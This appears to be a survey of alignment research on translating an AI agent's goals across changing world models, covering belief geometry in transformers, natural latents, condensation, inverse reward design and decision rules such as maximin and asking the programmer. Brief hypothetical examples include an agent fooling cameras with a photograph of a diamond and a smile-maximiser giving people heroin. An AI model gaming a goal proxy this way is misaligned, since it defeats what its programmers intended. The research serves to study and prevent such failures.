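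The researchers used linear regression to look for these points in the network's 64-dimensional internal activity, and recovered the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the pairing between sequences and points, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

The researchers used a second process to test whether the network represented more than the next symbol. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol but differ about later ones. Distances in the network's representation matched distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95) but matched distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The researchers found the belief states only when they combined the activity of all layers.

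Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, studied how neural networks represent data that no finite classical model can generate. A model with a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate one of their processes. Another has no finite quantum model either, but a three-dimensional "post-quantum" model can generate it. This model updates a list of numbers as a probability model would, but the numbers need not be probabilities of hidden states or describe a quantum system. The sequences consist of ordinary symbols, and the networks ran on ordinary computers.

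The researchers trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network on four processes. They looked for a linear map, plus a constant, from each network's activity to the beliefs of an ideal observer using the smallest model. For comparison, they tried untrained networks and a classical approximation that predicts from the last three symbols. In the transformer and one of the recurrent networks, the angles between the recovered beliefs matched those of the smallest model with R² between 0.99 and 1. For the classical approximation, R² was between 0.42 and 0.56 on the one-qubit process and 0.36 on the post-quantum one. Untrained networks also fitted poorly.

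This is good evidence that networks of different designs learn the same predictive structure from the same data. Riechers and colleagues point out that this structure is unique up to a linear transformation, so the earlier method of matching two networks on shared inputs should work here too, with a linear map in place of a rotation. But the experiments test only whether the beliefs are present, not whether the networks discard everything else. A network might still keep a distinction that matters for a goal but not for prediction. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so linear representation isn't inevitable.

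Later work tested more complicated processes. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained a transformer on five independent processes at once. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activity, whereas a representation of all their joint states would have needed 135. Such a factored representation would help an agent whose goal concerned only one of the processes. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied a case closer to an agent that acts. Its transformers learned to predict the exchanges between two agents, and represented each agent's beliefs separately.

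There is much less evidence from ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that success on artificial sequences doesn't show that a network tracks such beliefs when it reads real text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a large pretrained language model for similar structures. Tests of prediction and of causal influence both supported the interpretation for only one group of features, and the paper calls its findings preliminary.

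## Natural latents and condensation as shared concepts

Two agents have the same minimal predictive states only if they agree about every future reading. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) require agreement about only two parts of the world. They study when an agent can be sure that a latent variable in its own model is a function of the latent variables in another agent's model. The two models can also belong to one agent, before and after a change.

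### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same environment. They assign the same probabilities to two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, which might be readings from two places or two times. They may disagree about everything else and may explain the readings with different latent variables.

A latent variable Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ:

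P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

The unknown bias of a die, for example, mediates between two rolls of it. A latent variable R is *redundant* if either observed variable alone determines it, so R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it.

A *natural latent* both mediates and is redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. You can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, observing the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

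Wentworth and Lorell first prove that every mediator determines every redundant latent. Let Λ be a mediator and let R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal R, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

Therefore, a natural latent is a function of every mediator, and any two natural latents over the same variables determine each other.

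### When translation is guaranteed

Suppose Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate between X₁ and X₂. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. It mediates trivially, because given X₁ there is nothing left to learn about X₁. Alice's guarantee must cover this case, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

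This gives some goals a unique translation. Suppose the old utility depends only on a natural latent Λ = f₁(X₁), and the new model has a latent that mediates between the same two variables. The translation map sends each value b of the new latent to the only value that f₁(X₁) can take given b. This map is unique except on values of b with probability zero. Rotating the new model's latent variables doesn't make the translation ambiguous, because f₁ computes the old latent from the readings.

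As with predictive states, the price is that many goals don't qualify, such as "lamp 1 on" in the two-lamp example.

### Two batches of coin flips

Most real examples meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the average number of bits needed to specify R for someone who already knows one of the observed variables. The first theorem then becomes

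H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(R | Λ) is the average uncertainty about R that remains given Λ.

In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median R, the side that came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips to get a second median. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly.

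The first batch determines R, and the second nearly does, leaving R in doubt only if the bias is close to one half. A batch locates the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so R is in doubt for about 6% of coins, with roughly one bit of uncertainty for each. That suggests an average of 0.06 bits, and an exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

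A shorter argument, which the paper leaves as an exercise, halves this bound. Given the bias, the second batch adds no information about the first. So someone who knows the bias can predict the first median at least as well as someone who knows only the second batch, and their remaining uncertainty about it is at most 0.058 bits.

Neither the median nor the exact bias is a natural latent here. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median is a poor mediator because it accounts for less than one bit. The exact bias mediates perfectly, but a batch reveals only its first digit or two, and the rest would take infinitely many bits to specify. Rounding the bias is a compromise, since finer rounding keeps more of the shared information but creates more borderline cases.

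Wentworth and Lorell still count a die's bias as approximately natural, since two large batches of rolls give nearly the same estimate. Their earlier work used a looser definition that allowed noisy estimates. They announced a proof that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too, but withdrew it after finding a fatal flaw.

### Where natural latents are missing

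An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) that each of them determines. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the readings of two gauges on a pump, each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, so every combination of readings can occur. Then f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) must hold for every combination, which is possible only if both functions are constant. But the gauges usually agree, and their readings are still correlated after conditioning on a constant, so no exact natural latent exists.

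"The pump is running" is not a good approximate one either. If the pump is equally likely to be running or idle, a single reading leaves 0.47 of the original one bit of uncertainty about its state. Grouping the readings helps if the pump stays in the same state. With twenty readings from each gauge, the uncertainty falls far below a thousandth of a bit. Wentworth and Lorell recommend such grouping, partly because their error bound gets worse as the number of separate variables grows.

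The agents must also divide their observations into variables in the same way. Suppose two thermometers always give the same reading. If we treat each thermometer as a variable, the reading is a natural latent. We can also describe exactly the same data using the average of the two readings and the difference between them. The difference is always zero, so these two variables share no information, and the only natural latent is a constant.

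A goal may also concern something recorded in only one part of the data. If Carol has bet on the seventeenth flip of the first batch, no natural latent over the two batches contains the outcome she cares about, because the second batch gives no information about that flip.

### Small average errors and unusual states

The approximation errors in these theorems are averages over the distribution the agents expect. An agent with a goal may deliberately bring about states that are rare under this distribution.

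In the earlier vault example, a real diamond has probability 0.9 and a convincing photograph 0.001. If two error-free cameras now watch the vault, "the cameras show a diamond" is an exact natural latent. "The vault contains a diamond" is an approximate one, with a redundancy error of about 0.011 bits and a mediation error of about 0.008 bits, both much smaller than the coin's 0.058. The two latents are almost the same on average, but they have opposite values in the photograph state, and an agent that can put up a photograph controls how often that state occurs.

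*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier piece by the same two researchers, gives a more extreme example. A channel is meant to carry a million random bits from X₁ to X₂. Alice thinks it works, except with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, in which case the output is unrelated to the input. Bob thinks the output is unrelated to the input, except with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, in which case the channel works. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Alice can use the whole message as her latent, and Bob can use a constant. Each latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit under the distribution of the person using it, even though Alice's contains a million more bits of information about the message than Bob's.

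This example doesn't contradict the theorem about Alice and Bob, which assumes that they agree exactly about the observed variables. But the example rules out a natural extension of the theorem to agents who agree approximately. One commenter replied that small amounts of evidence often should change how we divide up the world, as when one short paper settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. That seems right as a description of learning, but it doesn't help an agent whose goal referred to something in the old division.

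The researchers found a partial repair, which is to construct a latent by redrawing each observed variable at random, given the others. Alice's and Bob's constructed latents still contain very different amounts of information, but what each value implies about the message differs by at most about 100 bits. A more general version of this bound weakens as the number of variables grows.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) shows that if a latent remains natural however the weights in a mixture of distributions change, it is also natural for each distribution in the mixture. An agent might therefore prefer latents that pass this test. In the vault, this would favor the wrong latent, "the cameras show a diamond", which passes whatever the weights. "The vault contains a diamond" fails because the images would no longer reveal whether the diamond was there if photographs became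 common.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a world model contains many concepts at different scales. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of *condensation* deals with systems of concepts.

Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at a time, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The clerk can store any number of notebooks but wants to fetch as little text as possible. Condensation minimises the reading needed to answer particular questions, whereas ordinary compression shortens the whole file and may make it unreadable. Condensation therefore favours putting shared information in its own notebook. In *Condensation & Relevance* (2026), Demski calls the result "local relevance", because a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical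 question.

In the probabilistic version, the questions are observed variables and the notebooks are latent variables. Each latent has a *scope*, the set of observed variables it contributes to, and the latents that contribute to a variable must together be enough to reconstruct it. For any set of observed variables, the *conditioned score* adds up the information in every latent whose scope overlaps the set, leaving out whatever latents with larger scopes already supply, since the clerk will have fetched those notebooks too. The score is never lower than the set's joint entropy. If the two are equal for every set, the condensation is *perfect*.

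*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal probability. The first two words together contain three bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word.

| How the model stores the topic | Bits read for words 1 and 2 |
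|---|---|
| Separately within each word | 4 |
| Once, for words 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| Once for words 2 and 3, and again within word 1 | 4 |

Only the second arrangement is perfect, because the others make the reader pay for the topic twice.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives two conditions for perfect condensation to be possible. First, any single variable in a latent's scope must determine the latent. For example, if the variables are words and the latent is their topic, each word alone must reveal the topic. Second, each latent can depend directly only on latents with larger scopes.

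Eisenstat's *objectivity theorem* concerns two condensations of the same variables. For any set of these variables, each condensation has a collection of latents, namely all those whose scopes include the whole set. If both condensations are perfect, each collection is a function of the other. If they are only approximately perfect, some of the information may be in neighbouring latents. Recovering one model's collection may then require a somewhat larger collection from the other, and the theorem bounds the remaining error. The agreement theorem for exact natural latents is a special case, with one shared latent and a private remainder for each variable.

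The theorem matches collections of latents, but the individual latents may differ. Suppose two agents record each word by its topic and its position in a list for that topic. One agent lists "cat" first among animals and "hammer" first among tools, while the other lists "cat" and "saw" first. Both condensations are perfect, but "first in its list" means something different in each. The topic and position together give the word in either model, so a goal about words or topics translates uniquely. A goal about position also translates, but into a goal about the other agent's topic and position latents combined.

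Some data have no perfect condensation, which Demski attributes to negative interaction information. For example, suppose two bits are fair coin tosses and a third records whether they match. Any two of these three bits are independent, so no non-constant latent can be recovered from each of the two separately. Without shared latents, recovering all three bits requires reading 3 bits, although together they contain only 2 bits of information.

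### Almost perfect condensation and the random walk

Perfect condensation also excludes the bias of a coin, because one flip doesn't determine it. Eisenstat therefore defines *almost perfect condensation*, in which a latent only has to be nearly recoverable from any set that contains more than k of the variables in its scope. The definition also limits the number of latents and requires any two collections of latents, each closed under adding latents with larger scopes, to be nearly independent given the latents they share.

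His example is a bag of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. A single sum reveals little about either die, but the whole collection can reveal the biases if each die contributes to many sums.

Two such models correspond more closely when their latents are well separated. A model's latents are well separated if, for any two with different scopes, one scope contains more than k variables that the other lacks, with an exception for latents that belong to a single variable. If both models are well separated, their latents match one to one. If only one is, each of its latents corresponds to a group of latents in the other model. If neither is, a small set of latents in one model still determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat describes these results informally, without full statements or proofs.

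*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that a score close to its minimum implies the definition's recovery and independence conditions. The reverse also holds, with a larger error, if one strengthens the recovery condition.

In July 2026 Eisenstat used a random walk to show what happens without good separation. The walk moves up or down one unit at each step with equal probability. A model can cut the walk at some step, record the position there, and repeat this on each piece until only single steps remain. The two sides of a cut are independent given the position at the cut, so the latents have exactly the required independence wherever the model cuts the walk.

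Suppose the walk starts at zero and lasts 1,000 steps. One model cuts it first at step 500. Another cuts it first at step 400 and then at step 700. The first model's main latent has no single counterpart in the second, but a few of the second model's latents nearly determine it.

| What we know | Typical error in the position at step 500 |
|---|---|
| Only the start | 22 |
| The position at step 400 | 10 |
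| The positions at steps 400 and 700 | 8 |
| The positions at steps 400, 520 and 700 | 4 |

The correspondence is therefore few-to-one. Eisenstat thinks models like these may still be similar enough for us to learn something about the data, and asks whether a closer match is possible.

The leftover error can matter for a goal. Suppose the agent wants the position at step 500 to be high. The best estimate from steps 400 and 700 is two thirds of the position at step 400 plus one third of the position at step 700. An agent that adopted this estimate as its utility would have a reason to push the walk upwards at step 600, which is too late to affect the position at step 500. The second model records the position at step 500, but only in a latent of small scope. The agent can keep its goal exactly by using that latent, though the model's large-scale concepts don't mark it as important.

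### Criticism of natural abstractions

Natural latents belong to a larger programme based on Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, that many different minds will learn to use similar concepts. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote out proofs for several of the programme's early results and criticised its progress, methods and relevance to AI alignment.

Critics objected that the early theorems concerned infinite limits. One said that a theorem about infinitely many variables doesn't explain the concept of a window, since there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed that the finite case was the important one and said it had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorems need only two variables and give explicit error bounds, so they largely answer this objection.

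The critics also pointed out that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world, and that nobody would define variables that mix the states of five distant places. One of the critics answered that physicists do describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes all the positions. Such a change of variables can remove a natural latent altogether, as in the example of the two thermometers. This is less of a problem for de Blanc's agent, because its sensors keep their identities when its model changes, so it can still treat each one as a separate variable.

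Another complaint was that nobody had run a major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. He said he was trying to find the right theory first, because experiments are hard to interpret before one knows what to measure. Wentworth and Lorell also cite indirect evidence. Children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have had most of the concept. Neural networks contain many features that people can interpret, and researchers have merged separate networks. This is reasonable evidence that minds converge on common concepts in common situations, but it doesn't show whether they would agree about the rare states in which the diamond's image doesn't match the diamond itself.

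Kirchner computed a version of the condensation score for features from small language models. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity with a few active features at a time, came 86% of the way to the best possible score. In another test, the model had to identify which of 50 words had been repeated. The autoencoder split this concept into separate features for individual words, and a simpler statistical method scored better. On random stretches of web text, no method found shared concepts, perhaps because Kirchner used word positions as the observed variables. He did not test whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts, which is the theory's main claim.

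Demski has reservations about condensation as a model of thinking. It doesn't account for how much computation thinking takes, and its rule that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag is artificial. He thinks the rule's main justification is the theorems it makes possible.

Even where shared concepts exist, a goal has to refer to the right one. One commenter worried that a realistic agent would have a vast number of natural latents, many about things like obscure microbes, and that the theory doesn't identify the ones that matter. The reply was that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. An agent could use this to rank its concepts by how widely they apply, but that ranking may not match the programmer's priorities. For example, a programmer may care more about one sick child than about the temperature of the atmosphere.

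## Acting when several translations remain

An agent that has run out of ways to narrow down its translations may still have several left, and it has to act anyway. Let U₁, …, Uₙ be the remaining translated utilities, pᵢ the probability that Uᵢ is what the programmer meant, and Eᵢ(π) the expected utility of a policy π under Uᵢ. Four rules for choosing a policy have received most of the attention.

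| Rule | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Averaging | Picks the policy π with the highest Σᵢ pᵢEᵢ(π) |
| Maximin | Picks the policy with the best worst case, minᵢ Eᵢ(π) |
| Unanimity | Keeps to a default policy d unless some π has Eᵢ(π) ≥ Eᵢ(d) for every i, and a strictly higher value for at least one |
| Asking | Asks someone which goal the programmer meant, if the answer is worth more than the question costs |

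A reliable answer is worth

Σᵢ pᵢ max_π Eᵢ(π) − max_π Σᵢ pᵢEᵢ(π).

The first term is the expected utility of an agent that learns the goal before acting, and the second is the highest expected utility it can achieve without learning the goal. The difference is never negative.

### The rules applied to two lamps

The agent that has found a switch for lamp 1 thinks all four lamp states are equally likely and has the four candidate goals a, b, 1−a and 1−b. If it can act only once, it has the following options.

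| Act | a | b | 1−a | 1−b | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, or toggle both | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Turn lamp 1 on | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Turn lamp 1 off | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Averaging with equal weights gives no guidance, since the averaged utility is ½ in every state. The agent is indifferent between states but may still act, because any other preference, such as a slight wish to save electricity, will decide what it does with the lamps.

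With unequal weights, the averaged utility is a constant plus

(p_a − p_1−a) a + (p_b − p_1−b) b.

Opposite goals cancel, leaving only the difference between their weights. With the description-length weights of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, the result is (2/9)a + (1/9)b. The agent then wants both lamps on and cares twice as much about lamp 1, a goal that matches none of the four candidates.

Under maximin, waiting is optimal, and so is toggling both. No policy can have a worst case above ½, because its values under a and 1−a add up to 1. The agent also waits under unanimity, because turning lamp 1 on does better under a and worse under 1−a.

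If the agent learns the goal first, it can achieve a or 1−a for certain with one act, but gets only ½ under b or 1−b. Its expected utility rises from ½ to ¾, so asking is worth up to ¼. If it can take two steps, it can achieve any of the four goals for certain, and asking is worth up to ½.

The rules lead to different actions only where the translations of a goal differ. If the programmer also wanted a warm room, and every translation preserves that, then the agent should turn up the heating under averaging, maximin or unanimity.

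### Which rivals to admit

Suppose the agent is certain that both lamps are off. If it requires translations to respect this starting belief, only the goals a and b remain. Toggling both lamps achieves both goals, so the agent should toggle under every rule. If it admits all four goals, toggling fails to achieve 1−a and 1−b, while waiting fails to achieve a and b. Under maximin, the agent then does best to toss a fair coin between toggling and waiting, and under unanimity it waits. The choice differs even though the lamps and the agent's beliefs about them are the same in both cases.

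Maximin is also sensitive to a single odd translation. For example, 999 of 1,000 surviving translations might give a warm room the value 1 and a cold room 0, while the last does the opposite. If the agent waits, the room is equally likely to end up warm or cold. Heating the room has a worst-case expected value of 0 and waiting has ½, so a maximin agent leaves the heating off. It would do this even if the odd translation had a probability of one in a trillion, because maximin doesn't use probabilities. An agent that averaged the translations with equal weights would turn the heating on.

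A degenerate map can cause a similar problem. Suppose the pump model's constant map, which gives every new state a utility of 2/7, remains alongside the grouping by pump A, and the agent acquires a switch for A. If A runs with probability r, the worst-case expected utility is the smaller of r and 2/7, so the agent has no reason to run A more than 2/7 of the time.

There are infinitely many blends of exact maps, but they never lower a policy's worst case, because the policy's value under a blend lies between its values under the maps in the blend. Blends do cause difficulty for an agent that averages over maps, since it must decide how to spread its probability over a continuum of them.

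If the agent ignores any translation with a probability below, say, 1%, the goals it ignores depend on how finely the translations are listed. It would keep a goal with a probability of 3% listed as a single entry, but ignore that goal if the list split it into ten slightly different versions of 0.3% each.

### Rivals without a shared scale

The lamp goals are easy to compare because they all get their values from the same U, with success worth 1 and failure 0. The two possible translations of Newtonian mass, rest mass and relativistic mass, are harder to compare. Suppose an agent that wants as much mass as possible has a 1 kg rock and three options.

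| Option | Rest mass (kg) | Relativistic mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the rock alone | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch a second rock | 2 | 2 |
| Accelerate the rock to 99.5% of light speed | 1 | 10 |

With equal weights and kilograms as the unit, accelerating the rock scores 5.5 and fetching another scores 2. But perhaps neither notion of mass should dominate just because it can reach bigger numbers. If we rescale each column so that its worst option is 0 and its best is 1, fetching scores 0.56 and accelerating 0.5, so the agent fetches another rock. If the agent can also throw its rock away, which leaves it with no mass of either kind, the ranges change. Fetching then scores 0.6 and accelerating 0.75, so the agent accelerates its rock instead, even though it would never throw the rock away.

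There is a decent argument for using kilograms. The two masses agree for slow objects, the only ones the programmer had in mind, so we can match the scales there. But one notion can still dominate wherever the agent can reach very high speeds. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes the same problem for an objective that adds total wellbeing to average wellbeing. An exchange rate that seems sensible for today's population could make the average irrelevant if technology allowed a much larger one. Eckersley also considers subtler combinations, including an imaginary parliament of theories and "softmin", which gives priority to whichever objective is doing worst without ignoring the others. He finds some version of the exchange-rate problem in all of them.

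The rules differ in how much they require the rivals' utilities to be comparable. Adding a constant to one rival's utilities doesn't affect averaging, but it can change which rival is worst off, and therefore what maximin recommends. Multiplying one rival's utilities by ten can affect both rules. Neither change affects unanimity, which depends only on whether each rival ranks an option above the default. But unanimity gives every rival a veto, however little is at stake, and often leaves several options open. For example, fetching and accelerating both pass because neither lowers either kind of mass, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them.

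### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out a method for finding the set of candidate goals and then acting cautiously. They treat the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer had certain training environments in mind and chose a reward that led to good behaviour there. For a true reward w and a written reward v, they assume

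P(v | w) ∝ exp(β × R(v, w)),

where R(v, w) is how much true reward an agent earns in training if it follows v, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over true rewards.

In their example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava. No training map contains any, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour in training. The robot should therefore treat the value of lava as unknown, even if Alice's reward function happens to give it a number.

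For the harder tests, the researchers gave the robot 50 numerical features per cell instead of a terrain label. The written reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into lava, while one that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case did so much less often. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which one sensor read as the target and the other as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The method worked less well when the written reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target before the robot began to reason about rewards.

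For the two lamps, this inference doesn't change the agent's probabilities. With a symmetric starting belief, each policy in the old model has the same expected utility under all four goals, so the programmer was equally likely to choose U = a whichever goal is the true one. This is the right result, since the old environment contained no evidence about which goal is true, but the decision rule must then handle all of the original uncertainty.

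Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected averaging because it amounts to planning with the mean reward, which discards the uncertainty they had just calculated. If positive and negative values for lava are equally likely, the mean is zero and the robot takes the short cut. They instead used maximin over a sample of rewards, finding the worst reward either for a whole route or separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more cautious and proved considerably more robust. They suspect that this was because a limited sample may not contain any single reward that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

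Taking the worst case at each point can also leave the agent with no reason to be cautious. Every state of the lamps fails two of the four goals, so the worst value is 0 in every state, and the agent no longer prefers waiting to turning lamp 1 on. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares taking the worst of 100 sampled rewards with subtracting 100 times their variance at each state. Subtracting the variance wouldn't help with the lamps either, because it is ¼ in every state.

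Maximin also needs a zero point. Suppose the agent must choose between two actions, and we shift each candidate reward so that the second action scores 0. The agent will now take the first action only if every candidate prefers it, because otherwise its worst case is negative. Maximin then amounts to a unanimity rule with the second action as the default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. If the starting position scores 0, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. They got the best results by giving the average features of the training route a score of 0, which encourages the robot to act much as it did in training. They attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, and expect the right reference point to vary.

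They also admit that a robot which avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expect that it would do better to use its uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also works only if something close to the true reward is among the candidates. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, for instance, probably no linear reward would be right. An agent changing world models has the same problem when no good translation exists, because caution can't make up for having only bad candidates.

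### Noticing the disagreement

Unanimity has a counterpart in machine learning. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) call the general problem *inductive ambiguity identification*, which means detecting when a system's training data don't determine an answer. They retell a parable about a neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, until someone noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A better system would have detected that its training data included no American tanks in sunshine, and requested information about one.

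In "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, the system keeps every hypothesis that fits its data. It answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person for the correct label. With the lamps, it could show the programmer the state 10 and ask whether that counts as success. If the programmer says yes, only a and 1−b remain. These disagree on the state 11, so a second label identifies the goal.

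Under suitable conditions, KWIK learning makes no serious mistakes and asks a limited number of questions. But this guarantee requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. At the time of the paper, efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones. A variant that allows all the hypotheses to be wrong may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

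A *conservative concept* applies similar caution to what the agent makes. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must produce screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the examples might allow extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make. The narrowest rule would allow only exact copies of the 10,000 screwdrivers, which the system can't produce. One option Taylor and colleagues suggest is to count only unambiguous cases as screwdrivers.

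Maximin works well for the diamond maximiser, whose goal could translate to counting both carbon isotopes equally, only carbon-12, or only carbon-13. A diamond with the natural mixture of isotopes is worth 1 per atom under all three translations. Raising the share of carbon-13 lowers that value if only carbon-12 counts, and reducing the share lowers it if only carbon-13 counts. An agent using maximin therefore makes diamonds with exactly the natural mixture, the kind its programmers knew. This depends on such diamonds still being available, and an agent whose goal was to protect souls has no similarly familiar case to use.

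Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* extends the idea to an agent's methods. An agent with the goal of producing smiles might use only methods that resemble existing ones, so it might give people heroin but would not invent new drugs. According to the article, this does not solve the alignment problem, but the result is closer to what the programmers wanted than a universe of tiny molecular smiley faces.

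Researchers have also tried to define when a change of model should trigger caution. In *model splintering*, a goal that was clear in the old model has several natural versions in the new one, and they disagree about situations that can actually occur. Suppose a machine learned to count red objects in a factory where every object was either a red smooth cube or a blue furry egg. In a more detailed model, the goal could be

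α × (red) + β × (smooth) + γ × (cube), with α + β + γ = 1.

All these versions agree about the old objects. A red furry cube is worth α + γ, which can be anything if some weights may be negative. The proposal is for the agent to grow more cautious, or ask, as the versions diverge. Adding detail doesn't always cause splintering. If some red cubes turn out to be slightly purple, every version can still agree about them.

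Whether a goal splinters depends heavily on which versions of it count as "natural". "Count every red object except this one" also fits the old data, and if we accepted it as a version of the goal, every new object would cause splintering. Excluding such exceptions seems reasonable, but it could exclude the correct goal. For example, a factory might keep one cube and one egg in a display case for visitors, and the machine should leave those two alone.

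This work also gives a good reason not to translate a goal one step at a time. Suppose all the red objects in training were cubes. The agent first moves to a wider environment with a model that records only colour, so its goal is still to count red objects. When it later adds shape to its model, many red objects are not cubes, so the translation looks obvious. But the intermediate model has hidden an unresolved ambiguity. If the agent had compared the final model directly with the training data, it would have noticed that the goal might have been about cubes.

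### Asking someone who may not know

*Assistance games*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, build deference into the agent's objective. In Taylor and colleagues' description, a person and an agent cooperate to maximise the person's value function, which only the person knows, so the agent can learn about it from the person's actions. If the programmer turns lamp 1 on, the agent can infer that the goal is probably a. If the programmer leaves the switch alone, b and 1−b become more likely, and the programmer and agent need a further signal to tell b from 1−b.

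The agent also has to decide when a question is worth asking. Eckersley suggests that it take the action most likely to be best if that action's probability exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With two steps available and equal weights, four policies tie, so the agent asks. With the weights from description length, the leading policy has probability 4/9 and the runner-up 2/9, so a margin of 0.1 would let the agent act on a goal that is more likely wrong than right. The rule also leaves out how much is at stake, which the formula for the value of an answer includes.

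An agent needs some knowledge of what people care about to choose which questions to ask them. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares worries about a system that spends weeks asking whether altitude matters to human happiness, and asks whether humans need brains only after its programmers have lost interest. The agent could ask the highest-stakes questions first, but it would have to estimate the stakes using the same utilities it is unsure about.

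Even a willing programmer may answer wrongly. Suppose the programmer names the right lamp goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. With two steps available, the agent's expected utility after asking is 0.8 rather than 1, so the answer is worth 0.3 rather than 0.5.

A worse problem arises if the programmer still thinks in the old model. Suppose the agent asks which lamp the goal was about, and the programmer replies "lamp 1". The agent needs a translation map to interpret this phrase from the old model, so all four maps remain possible. The agent would do better to turn on a lamp in front of the programmer and ask whether this is an improvement. This works only if the programmer can see the lamps, because the old sensor's display shows only whether the lamps agree.

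The programmer may also have no answer to give. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that inverse reward design assumes a designer who implicitly knows the true reward. That assumption is plausible for lava, since Alice would object to it at once if anyone mentioned it. It is much less plausible for a programmer who has never heard of relativity and must choose between two kinds of mass. The agent could explain the difference, but the programmer's choice may then depend on how the agent explains it.

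Eckersley points out that systems which learn from human comparisons usually treat "I can't decide" as a lack of information or as a sign that the options are about equally good. He argues that it can also mean the person is torn between objectives that cannot be traded off. If two options are about equally good, the agent can safely pick either, but if the person is torn, either choice may be a serious loss.

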